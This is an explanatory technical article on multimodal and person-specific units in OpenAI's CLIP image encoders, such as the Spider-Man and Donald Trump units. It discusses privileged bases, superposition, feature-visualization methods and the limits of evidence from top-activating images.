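# Multimodal and person-specific neurons in CLIP as evidence for unit-level concepts

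## CLIP, its units and what a privileged basis is

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI announced in January 2021. It scores how well an image and a piece of text match. In one mid-sized version, RN50x4, a late layer computes 2,560 numbers for each cell of a coarse grid over the image. One of these, called unit 244, rises when the image shows a person in a Spider-Man costume. It also rises for comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, for real spiders, and for a picture that contains only the printed word "spider". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes this unit and many others that respond similarly to a person, a place, an emotion or a brand across photographs, drawings and printed text.

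A unit that responds to one subject in photographs, drawings and writing seems to represent that subject as a concept. If all of CLIP worked this way, a researcher could find out what it represents by examining its units one by one. But CLIP can often recognise that a photograph comes from San Francisco, and OpenAI reported in the post announcing these units that its researchers had looked for a San Francisco unit without finding one. It is unclear whether CLIP generally holds concepts in single units, or whether unit 244 is an exception and most concepts are spread over many units. Part of the answer depends on how CLIP computes its score, because there is a special reason to examine individual units in some of its layers but not in others.

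### Training and architecture

CLIP consists of an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into another list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and scores every image against every caption, which gives N × N scores, only N of which belong to true pairs. With their batch size of 32,768, one step involves about a billion scores. The training objective, or loss, rewards the network for picking out the right caption for each image among the N in the batch, and the right image for each caption. The training is called "contrastive" because the network learns by telling true pairs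 from mismatched ones, without a fixed list of categories.

The score itself is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Write I for the image embedding and T for the text embedding. The network multiplies them coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products (the dot product, I·T), and divides by the lengths of both:

sim(I, T) = I·T / (|I| |T|)

The result lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the angle between the two lists. During training, CLIP multiplies the scores by a learned scale factor, the temperature, before comparing them across the batch.

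Once trained, CLIP can sort images into categories it was not specifically trained to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes each category name into a template such as "A photo of a dog", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and assigns the image to the category whose sentence is most similar to it. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand categories, the best CLIP model matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on.

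Captions may help explain why a unit like number 244 arises. A film still of Spider-Man and a drawing of him have few pixels in common, but people write similar captions for both. Goh and colleagues suggest that abstract visual features may result naturally from aligning vision with text. Their claim concerns only the image encoder. When unit 244 responds to the word "spider", the word is in the pixels of the input image, and the text encoder is not involved. Goh and colleagues found it less interesting that the text encoder's output for a typed caption lines up with the right images, because CLIP is trained to produce that match.

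Radford and colleagues built the image encoder in two different designs. Five of their models are ResNets, convolutional networks that slide small filters over the image. The filters are arranged in blocks, and each block adds its output to its input. One of these models, RN50x4, is a ResNet-50 scaled up to use about four times the computation. Its last block outputs a 9 × 9 grid of positions with 2,560 channels at each. An attention-pooling layer then weighs the positions, combines them into one vector, and maps that vector linearly to an embedding of 640 numbers. Goh and colleagues described units from ResNets, mostly from the last block of RN50x4.

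The other three models are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and keeps a running vector for each patch, plus one for an extra position called the class token. These running vectors are called the residual stream. Attention layers, whose parallel heads move information between positions, alternate with MLP layers, which are small two-step networks that work on each position separately. Both kinds of layer add to the residual stream. After the last layer, the network maps the class token's vector linearly to the embedding and discards the other vectors. In ViT-L/14, the largest of the three models, each vector in the residual stream has 1,024 numbers and the embedding has 768.

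### Units, directions and codes

A unit, or neuron, is one channel of a layer. Its activation is a single number for each image, or for each position in the image. A direction is any weighted combination of the units in a layer, so a layer has infinitely many directions. An image's value along a direction is the weighted sum of its activations. Each unit is also a direction. In RN50x4, for example, the layer containing unit 244 has 2,560 units, and unit 244 is the direction with weight 1 on channel 244 and weight 0 on the other 2,559.

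Neuroscientists were debating how such units might represent concepts well before CLIP was trained. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives the traditional contrast between a local code, in which a single neuron encodes a concept, and a distributed code, in which a pattern across many neurons does. Distributed codes can differ widely, and Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes them using an example about coloured shapes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. A purely local code has a unit for every pair, such as "green square". Another code has one unit for green and another for square, so a green square switches on both, but each unit still means something by itself. Olah calls this composition. A third code numbers sixteen coloured shapes in binary and uses four units as the digits, so each unit is on for half of the shapes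 and means nothing in particular.

Olah treats the binary case as an extreme form of superposition. Superposition means that a layer stores more features than it has units, where a feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog. Suppose a layer has two units and stores three features, "dog", "trumpet" and "snow". Each feature has its own direction in the plane of the two units, 120 degrees from the others. Dog is (1, 0), trumpet is (−0.5, 0.87) and snow is (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

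| In the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Read-out for dog | Read-out for trumpet | Read-out for snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trumpet | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and trumpet | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The read-out is perfect when one feature is present and half strength when two are. When all three are present, their activations cancel. The scheme is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in any one image. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can find such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and recover them, using the same kind of read-out as in the table plus a learned offset. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept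 the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored extra ones at angles that were not right angles. The same network never stored extra features this way without the step that sets negative values to zero.

In the table, unit 1 changes its value for dogs, trumpets and snow. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. Superposition makes polysemantic units unavoidable because there are more features than units. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that units can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two units can store two features, with dog along (0.6, 0.8) and trumpet along (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere, but both units respond to both features because the code is rotated relative to the units. Olah mentions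 this as a third, trivial sense of "distributed" and sets it aside because rotating a code does not change its geometry.

Reading CLIP unit by unit is difficult because a concept can lack a unit of its own for three different reasons, and finding that it lacks one does not show which applies. Under composition, the concept may need several units, but units are still the right things to study. In a rotated code, there are only as many features as units, but a researcher has to find the rotation first. Under superposition, there are more features than units, so even a full list of units is too short.

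### Rotation and the privileged basis

The loss gives the network no reason to line up features in the final embedding with its units rather than with some other set of directions, because rotating the image and text embeddings together doesn't change their cosine similarity. For example, an image embedding of (3, 4) and a text embedding of (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Rotating both by about 53 degrees, with the matrix R whose rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), changes the image embedding to (−1.4, 4.8) and the text embedding to (0, 5). Every coordinate has changed, but the dot product, the lengths and the similarity are the same as before.

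This holds in any number of dimensions. A matrix R is orthogonal if RᵀR is the identity matrix, which makes it a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Then

(RI)·(RT) = IᵀRᵀRT = I·T

and lengths do not change either, because a squared length is the dot product of a vector with itself. The last step in each of CLIP's encoders is a linear map, so R can disappear into the weights of that map. For every trained CLIP there are therefore infinitely many others with the same architecture, the same scores for every image and caption, the same loss, and entirely different numbers in each slot of the embedding. If slot 17 stood for Spider-Man in one of them, it would stand for a mixture in nearly all the rest, and nothing in the training objective prefers the first.

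Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a non-privileged basis. Their example is word embeddings, which can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the next layer undoes it. CLIP's embedding has a little less freedom, since stretching an axis would change the lengths by which the cosine divides, but it can still be rotated, which is enough for the argument. More general theory doesn't fix the angle of the axes either. Klindt and colleagues build on proofs that a network trained on classification recovers the underlying variables of its data only up to a linear transformation, which could be a rotation. These proofs assume, among other things, that the data determine those variables and that training reaches its optimum.

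Rotating the activations does matter where the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. The most common such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take the activations (2, −1) and the same matrix R. Applying ReLU first gives (2, 0), and rotating that gives (1.2, 1.6). Rotating first gives (2, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the results differ, no change to the neighbouring weights can compensate for a rotation here, and the rotated network would generally compute something else. The only changes of axes that give the same result before or after ReLU are those that reorder the units or rescale them by positive amounts. The Spider-Man unit is number 244 only because of the starting weights, but the axis on which it lies is not arbitrary.

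A privileged basis is a set of axes that the network's own computation treats differently from rotated ones. ReLU also creates an incentive for features to align with these axes. A feature with its own unit can have a clean threshold below which weak or contrary evidence becomes zero and has no effect downstream. If the feature is spread across several units, ReLU clips each unit separately, and how much of the feature survives depends on what else those units represent. However, Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis does not guarantee alignment and is only the minimal condition under which it makes sense to ask whether a unit means something.

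Readers can check where the condition holds in CLIP's image encoders using the copy of OpenAI's model code in the documentation of Backprop, a software library. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmselfsup.models.utils.clip* gives the final steps of the vision transformer.

| Place in the image encoder | Function applied to each unit separately | Privileged by the architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, inside a block | ReLU | Yes |
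| ResNet, output of a block, including the 2,560 channels of the last one in RN50x4 | ReLU, after the block adds its input back in | Yes |
| ResNet, after attention pooling, and the final embedding | None | No |
| Transformer, hidden layer of each MLP (four times the stream's width) | QuickGELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | Yes |
| Transformer, residual stream | None, apart from small effects of normalisation | Hardly |
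| Transformer, final embedding | None | No |

Attention's softmax is nonlinear, but it acts on the match scores between positions, which it turns into weights, and not on the channels. The channels enter only through full matrices that could absorb a rotation, so the Spider-Man unit sits at the last place in RN50x4 where the architecture singles out individual units. Goh and colleagues often report negative activations, which are values from before the ReLU; the pooling layer receives zero in their place.

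In the transformers, the units with a privileged basis are those in the hidden layers of the MLPs. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) call these units neurons in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, and found them to be polysemantic, with single neurons covering pairs such as ships and cars. Looking for a Spider-Man coordinate in a transformer's residual stream would be less promising, because every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices that could absorb a rotation.

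The axes of real residual streams matter slightly more than this argument suggests. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a language model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values. If features lay at random angles, large values would be spread across all the coordinates. They first suspected layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the coordinates and scales each by its own learned factor, and so depends slightly on the axes. But the extreme values remained when they replaced it with a version that works the same in any rotated basis. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well and the extreme values in the stream disappeared, so the special axes were unnecessary.

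They therefore mainly suspected the training procedure, in particular Adam, a popular method for updating weights. Adam divides the update for each weight by a running measure of that weight's own recent gradients. On the first step, a gradient of (5, 0) produces an update proportional to (1, 0). Rotating that gradient by R gives (3, 4), which produces an update proportional to (1, 1) rather than to the rotated update, (0.6, 0.8). So Adam's behavior depends on the axes in which the weights are stored, even when the loss does not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not reach a firm conclusion. The follow-up post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reproduced the extreme coordinates in a language model of 12 million parameters and, in its title, attributes the privileged basis to Adam.

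More recent evidence again suggests that the axes are arbitrary. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared independently trained language models, from a two-layer transformer to one with 70 million parameters, and found that their residual streams differ by essentially a uniformly random rotation. One fitted rotation per pair of models was enough to transfer meaningful directions between them without retraining. This may not conflict with the extreme coordinates, since a stream could have a few dozen of those and still hold most of its features at arbitrary angles. None of these experiments used CLIP, but Radford and colleagues trained CLIP with Adam, so a mild preference for the stored axes is quite possible in the transformers' streams and even in the final embedding. That preference would be a side effect of training, and a weaker reason to expect one concept per coordinate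 than a ReLU on every unit.

### What a claim about single units has to show

A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask whether CLIP's units correspond to concepts. Answering takes evidence of five kinds.

1. Selectivity. When the unit is strongly active, its subject should be in the image. The few images that excite it most are not enough to establish this, because strong activations are much rarer than weak ones, and a unit that looks pure at its peak may respond to a mixture of things over the range where it usually operates.

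2. Invariance across forms. The unit should respond to the subject in photographs, in drawings and in writing. A detector of photographed faces can be highly selective and still fail, if it stays silent for a sketch or a printed name.

3. Use by the network. Later layers have to rely on the unit, which a researcher can check by changing its activation and watching CLIP's scores. A large effect is good evidence. A small one is harder to interpret, because, as Gandelsman and colleagues note for the transformers, many neurons encode the same concept and the others make up for the loss of one.

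4. Advantage over other directions. If random or learned combinations of units turn out to be just as meaningful, then the units are merely one place among many where concepts show up. Goh and colleagues had the impression that single neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, but they offered it as qualitative experience and not as a measurement. Comparisons with learned combinations, including those from sparse autoencoders (small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features), are a harder test.

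5. Prevalence. This involves two fractions that are easy to run together: the share of units that stand for some concept, and the share of the concepts CLIP recognises that have a unit. The first could be high while the second is tiny, since 2,560 units cannot provide one each for every person, city and object on the internet.

Unit 244 could pass the tests for selectivity, invariance and use by itself. Advantage and prevalence are properties of a whole layer, so a single example cannot establish them.

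## How multimodal neurons were found and how common they are

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh of OpenAI found the Spider-Man unit while looking through the images that most strongly activate individual CLIP units, according to the contribution notes of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Such images give only a first guess at what a unit responds to, so the team combined them with four other methods. The evidence that CLIP's units are selective and respond to the same concept in different forms depends largely on how reliable those methods are.

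### Top images and synthetic images

OpenAI uses the term "dataset examples" for the images that activate a unit most strongly. To find them, a researcher runs a large set of images through the network, records the unit's activation for each, and keeps those with the highest values. These are real pictures and easy to recognise, but they do not show which part of the picture the unit responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) points out that a unit with a strong response to a photograph of a bird on a branch could be responding to the bird or to the branch.

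Feature visualization builds an image instead of searching for one. A program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would change the unit's activation, shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without further constraints this tends to produce unrecognisable patterns, so researchers subtract a penalty for images that look unnatural. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the goal as

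x* = argmax (Φ(x) − R(x))

where Φ(x) is the unit's activation for the image x and R(x) is the penalty. If the unit responds to the bird, the result should contain feathers and no branch.

One synthetic image cannot show everything that a unit responds to if the unit responds to several kinds of picture. Nguyen and colleagues call such units multifaceted. Their main example is the output unit for "grocery store" in an ImageNet classifier, which has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shop front seen from the car park. Ordinary feature visualization tends to mix fragments of both. Nguyen and colleagues therefore sorted the photographs of a class into ten clusters, averaged 15 images near the centre of each cluster, and started the optimisation from each average, which gave ten distinct pictures. *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article in the online journal Distill, also warns that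 a synthetic image can mislead by showing only one facet.

CLIP's multimodal units are extreme examples of multifaceted units. Goh and colleagues developed a version of the method, faceted feature visualization, that lets the researcher choose the facet. They collect images on a theme, such as faces, and train a linear probe (a weighted sum) to tell them from ordinary images using the activations of a lower layer. They then look for the image x that maximises

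f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

The parts of this formula are:

- g(x) is the list of lower-layer activations for the image.
- f is the rest of the network up to the chosen unit, so f(g(x)) is the unit's activation. On its own, this first term would give ordinary feature visualization.
- ∇f(g(x)) is the gradient, which measures how much the unit's activation would rise if each lower-layer activation rose slightly.
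- ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The product of g(x) and the gradient estimates how much each lower-layer feature contributes to the unit.
- w holds the probe's weights, which are high for features typical of the theme. The second term is therefore large when features typical of faces are also the ones that activate the unit.

Suppose the lower layer has two features typical of faces, each with a probe weight of 1. "Eyes" has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5, while "skin" has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0, because skin doesn't affect the unit. The second term is then 1 × 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 × 0 = 1. A simpler term, wᵀg(x), would equal 5, and the program could raise it just by filling the image with skin. Goh and colleagues found that their version gives much better images, and they believe this is because the gradient filters out irrelevant features.

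The themes included text, faces, logos, architecture, indoor scenes and nature. A researcher who uses this method to ask for a face may well get something like one even from a unit for which faces hardly matter in practice, so the image is better evidence of which faces activate the unit most than of whether it is a face unit. Feature visualization also worked poorly on the largest CLIP models, and the team could not explain why.

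### Printed words and labelled plots

For a more direct test, the team rendered English dictionary words as images, ran them through the image encoder, and listed the words that activated each unit most. The images share a plain background, so they differ only in their letters. One unit that responds to the colour yellow, for example, also responds to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". OpenAI published visualizations and dataset examples for every unit of RN50x4 in Microscope, its online catalogue, so anyone can compare the proposed labels with the images behind them.

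All of these methods focus on what activates a unit most. To cover the rest of the range, Nick Cammarata, another member of the team, labelled more than 1,500 images by hand for plots of three units, which respond to Donald Trump, East Africa and mental illness respectively. The team divided each unit's range, from its most negative value to its most positive, into equal intervals and sampled the same number of images from each. Filling the most extreme intervals meant searching through millions of images. Cammarata chose categories with a hypothesis about the unit in mind, but assigned images to them without knowing how strongly each had activated the unit. Otherwise, he might have been more inclined to see the expected subject in images that had scored highly.

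The mental illness unit's strongest activations all came from images that the labeller categorized as negative mental states. The unit responds to words such as "depression" and "therapy", and more weakly to sad faces. Many images with negative activations showed pets, travel or sporting events.

Each plot gives the share of images at a given activation level that belong to a category. Goh and colleagues call this precision and warn that the plots do not show recall, which is the share of a category's images that activate the unit. Precision can be much higher than recall because strong activations are rare. Suppose that, out of a million images, 1,000 activate a unit strongly and 900 of those show its subject. Another 900,000 have activations near zero, and 9,000 of those (1%) also show the subject. The plot would show 90% at the top and 1% near zero, even though ten times as many images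 of the subject would be near zero as would activate the unit strongly.

### The Spider-Man unit form by form

Goh and colleagues compare unit 244 with a person detector in Inception V1, an older image classifier that learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs.

| Form | Unit 244, CLIP RN50x4 | Unit 483, Inception V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Responds to people in Spider-Man costumes and to real spiders | Responds to human faces |
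| Drawings | Responds to comics and drawings of Spider-Man and to spider-themed icons | No significant response to drawn faces |
| Printed words | Responds to "spider" and some other words | No significant response |

Unit 244 does well on invariance across forms, but its selectivity is harder to judge because it also responds to Spider-Man's secret identity, Peter Parker, and to heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. A strong activation is therefore good evidence that the image relates to Spider-Man or spiders, but weaker evidence that it shows Spider-Man himself. Unit 244 was not among the three units with labelled plots, so there is no comparable estimate of its precision at ordinary activation levels.

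The comparison shows how different the two units are but not why, because the networks differ in architecture, training data and training objective, and one unit responds to people in general while the other responds to a particular character. Goh and colleagues accept that earlier models may contain multimodal units that nobody has noticed. They found such units in every size of CLIP they examined, and similar features in an experimental version that learned to predict text word by word instead of matching images with captions. This suggests that learning from text matters more than the contrastive loss, although they give no measurement of the similarity.

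### Families of units

OpenAI's team sorted units from the final convolutional layers of four CLIP models into families by hand. The families include people, regions, emotions, religions, holidays, brands, fictional universes, art styles, colours, and time periods such as seasons or eras. Some units respond to traits such as age, gender or a moustache. A happiness unit responds to smiles and to the word "joy", and a surprise unit responds to wide-eyed faces and to "OMG!". The team also lists units that appear to count (17, 202 and 310) and one that responds to signs of digital alteration (1640).

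Other units are much less abstract. One responds to the letters "-ing", and its activation seems to depend roughly on how many single-letter changes would turn the printed text into "-ing". It still responds when the text is rotated or the font size changes. Goh and colleagues suspect that units like this help CLIP represent words it cannot fully read.

Most of the abstract units respond to related things as well as to their main subject. A "morning" unit, for example, responds weakly to pictures of breakfast. Because of these associations, CLIP's units don't fit the description of a "grandmother neuron" well. In neuroscience, that term means a hypothetical cell that responds very specifically to one complex thing, such as a person's grandmother. Neuroscientists also call some real cells "concept neurons", but Goh and colleagues worry that using this term for artificial neurons would encourage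 people to read too much into them. They prefer to think of the units as visual topic features, similar to the features in language models that respond to words from the same subject area.

In *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes by Feucht and Bau (2024), Feucht finds it surprising that CLIP keeps some high-level features in single units. But Feucht considers the comparison with brain cells a little strange, partly because CLIP has to extract high-level meaning to match images with captions.

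The topic reading is the more cautious one, and it fits unit 244 well. But if the unit responds to Spider-Man, his enemies and a spider on a wall, CLIP needs other units to identify which of them is in the picture.

### What the 76% measures

To estimate how common interpretable units are, Goh and colleagues examined 50 units sampled from the final convolutional layer. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable, 9 (18%) polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and 3 (6%) uninterpretable so far.

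The reported 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure is 64% to 88%. With a sample of 50 units, the standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50), or about 6 percentage points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The estimate for the smallest group, the uninterpretable units, is even less certain relative to its size. The sample contained only 3 of them, which gives an exact binomial interval of about 1% to 17%, or roughly 30 to 420 units in a layer of 2,560.

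These intervals account only for sampling error, and errors of judgement are probably the larger problem. The team wanted to find meanings, people are good at finding a common theme in a set of pictures, and Goh and colleagues describe no second rater who sorted the same units independently.

The 76% figure is the share of units that seem to have one clear meaning, not the share that are multimodal or that represent particular people. The "-ing" unit is interpretable but responds only to writing, and the yellow unit is interpretable and multimodal but has nothing to do with any person. Of these examples, only the Donald Trump unit is interpretable, multimodal and specific to a person. A unit can also be multimodal without being interpretable in this sense, if it responds to two unrelated subjects and to the words for both. Goh and colleagues give no percentage for multimodal units or person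 units. They estimate the size of only one family, the region units, at about 4% of the layer.

Automatic labelling gives a rough idea of how many units respond to writing. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) examined 512 units at the end of a smaller model, CLIP ResNet-50. MILAN, an existing program that describes the images that activate a unit most strongly, labelled 168 of the units "text". The paper's newer method could often replace that label with a particular word or a subject such as video games. About a third of the units therefore seem to have writing in the images that activate them most, and at least some of these respond to what the writing is about. Labels based on only those images do not establish whether the units also respond to photographs and drawings of the same subject, as multimodal units must.

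### Conjoined units

Some of CLIP's polysemantic units respond to subjects that have little to do with each other but whose names share letters. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to Christmas and "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these units "conjoined".

They had previously distinguished two explanations for a unit that responds to apparently unrelated subjects. The subjects may share a visual detail, in which case the unit is not really polysemantic, or the unit may detect two independent things. For example, a unit in Inception V1 responds to cars and to cats' heads. Feature visualization produced a complete cat's head with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car, so they concluded that the unit detects both, rather than a shared detail such as a resemblance between headlights and eyes. A conjoined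 unit falls between these explanations. Its subjects look alike in one facet, their spelling, and its responses then spread to other things connected with each subject.

Goh and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the subjects of some polysemantic units overlap in spelling. The overlap may be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart. The words may still be hard to distinguish in some images, such as those with very large lettering. Or sharing a unit may be an efficient way to pack many features into a layer, as in superposition. They also say they have not ruled out coincidence. Each subject has many facets, and with thousands of units, a few accidental overlaps in spelling are likely. One could test this by checking whether subjects that share a unit have more letters in common than randomly paired subjects do.

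The boundary between multimodal neurons and ordinary multifaceted units is blurred. Unit 244 responds to spiders and to Spider-Man in his red and blue suit. The two are connected mainly by a name, and people accept them as one concept because they know the Spider-Man story.

### What the strongest images leave out

The images that activate a unit most strongly show only a small part of what it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured the size of that part in a standard ResNet-50 classifier. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet images. They then added up the sizes of these changes and calculated what share came from the images that activated the unit most.

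| Images included | Share of a unit's total effect, all layers | Share in the last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 85% |

The top 15 images are about nine times as important as average ones, but they are too few to affect the total much. This matters more because weaker activations often have a different meaning. Unit 136 in the last group of layers activates strongly for skis, sleds and snowmobiles, and more weakly for dog-like animals. Among the three CLIP units with labelled plots, the East Africa unit changes similarly, from flags and country names at the highest activations to people's ethnicity at intermediate ones.

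Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people understand units in nine networks, including a CLIP ResNet-50. Participants saw images that activate a unit most and least, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. When the new images came from the extremes of the unit's activation range, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team repeated the test on the CLIP ResNet-50 and an ordinary ResNet-50 with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the reference images were synthetic.

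This is a serious problem for the idea that a few top images explain a CLIP unit, but it may not apply fully to the units that Goh and colleagues studied. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from many layers and found that CLIP's later layers were easier to understand than its early ones. They also used ImageNet photographs, which contain few celebrities, comics or printed words, so their tests would rarely have included the images that most strongly activate a unit like number 244.

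Even in the easy version of the task, people predict a unit's responses less accurately from synthetic images than from natural ones. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants predicted the responses of Inception V1 units with 82% accuracy from synthetic images and 92% from natural ones. Hand-picked units were not significantly easier than random ones, which offers mild reassurance that the examples researchers choose to publish are not unusually easy to interpret.

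Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a small circuit to Inception V1 that made its visualizations show unrelated pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on real photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Their test of an unaltered Inception V1 is more relevant to CLIP, since nobody has suggested that OpenAI tampered with CLIP in this way. They compared the activations caused by a synthetic image of a class with those caused by real photographs of it. The two were about as different as activations for photographs of unrelated classes through the first two thirds of the layers, and became more similar only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing where a function is highest and lowest does not allow reliable predictions about the rest of it without strong assumptions about the function. They recommend using feature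 visualization to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with real images, which Goh and colleagues did use.

A label can also fit every top image and still be too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that responds to two dogs and a cat but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both describe all three images that activate the unit, so both labels get a perfect score on a test that uses only those images. A stricter score divides the number of images that both activate the unit and fit the label by the number that do at least one of these, which gives 3/3 for "pet" and 3/6 for "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues call the first score recall because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, while Goh and colleagues call it precision because they treat the unit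 as a detector of the labelled subject. For unit 244, "Spider-Man" and "superhero" could fit many of the same top images. Telling them apart requires images of other superheroes, including ones that leave the unit inactive.

Checking labels over the full range is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people check one unit's label against every image in their dataset would cost about $600. At that price, checking one label for each of the 2,560 units in RN50x4's last block would cost about $1.5 million. Their sampling and rating methods cut the cost by a factor of about 150, which would bring the total to around $10,000. Their raters were also wrong about 13% of the time. At that error rate, if 10 images in 1,000 show a subject, a rater would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark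 about 129 others.

Even an accurate label for what activates a unit may not describe its effect on CLIP's output. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) studies the last-layer units of RN50x16, a larger relative of RN50x4. The attention-pooling layer that follows has many heads, each with its own weights for every unit, so a unit can push the embedding in different directions depending on which heads carry its signal. Restricting each unit to a single direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, while allowing one direction per unit-head pair kept it at 70.7%.

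One unit in that model contributes most for images of butterflies, and its pairing with one head contributes most for images of clothing with butterflies on it. Another unit contributes most for images of internet routers, but when Bu and Gandelsman described its main direction in words, the top terms included "kobe" and "redmond". "Routers" came first only when they paired the unit with a single head.

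## Units for people and places, and the many people without one

Donald Trump is the only person for whom OpenAI's researchers found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. They also studied this unit more closely than any other unit for a person, so it is the best case for the view that CLIP represents people with single units. According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the unit responds strongly to Trump in a wide variety of settings, including caricatures and effigies in many artistic media. It also responds to his political symbols and slogans, such as "Make America Great Again" hats and "The Wall". It responds more weakly to people who have worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

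### Measuring the Trump unit

Nick Cammarata labelled images for three units, including about 650 for the Trump unit. The resulting plot shows activations in standard deviations from zero because their raw scale is arbitrary. More than 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. A value that high would almost never occur on a bell curve, but the activations of CLIP's units have much thicker tails, which fall off roughly exponentially. An image could count as related to Trump without showing him, since the unit responds to his symbols as well as his face.

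The negative end of the plot contains musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr., and rainbow flags. Only four labelled images were in the category for black and LGBT subjects, so as a further check the team searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each without looking at the activations. Most of these images gave values of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. Easily recognised symbols, such as rainbow flags and photographs of King, consistently reached −4 or lower, while a picture of several teenagers raising their fists reached only −2.5.

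Because the ReLU sets all these negative values to zero, later layers cannot use the unit to detect rainbow flags. The pattern shows only which features the unit learned as evidence that an image is unrelated to Trump.

A second experiment started from people instead of activations. Goh and colleagues searched Google Images for "X giving a speech at a microphone", where X was one of eleven people, including Trump, Pence, Bannon, Hillary Clinton, Ted Cruz, Barack Obama, Steve Jobs and Nelson Mandela. They removed photographs that did not show the person's face clearly and recorded the unit's median activation for each person. Because the photographs have similar settings, differences between the medians should mostly reflect who is speaking. The researchers were struck by how well the unit's responses matched an informal sense of how closely each person is associated with Trump. They suggest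 thinking of a person unit as a landscape of associations, with the person as the tallest peak.

The two experiments measure different things. The labelled plot gives precision but not recall. The following invented numbers show how precision and recall would change with the threshold if someone used the unit as a detector. Suppose a collection of a million images includes 2,000 of Trump.

| Activation (invented example) | Images | Images of Trump | Precision |
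|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 standard deviations | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| 10 to 30 | 1,500 | 905 | 60% |
| Below 10 | 998,400 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A detector that fires above 30 standard deviations would be right 95% of the time but find only 95 of the 2,000 images, a recall of less than 5%. Lowering the threshold to 10 would raise recall to 50% but reduce precision to 62.5%. The labelled plot could not show this trade-off because it omits the number of images at each activation level.

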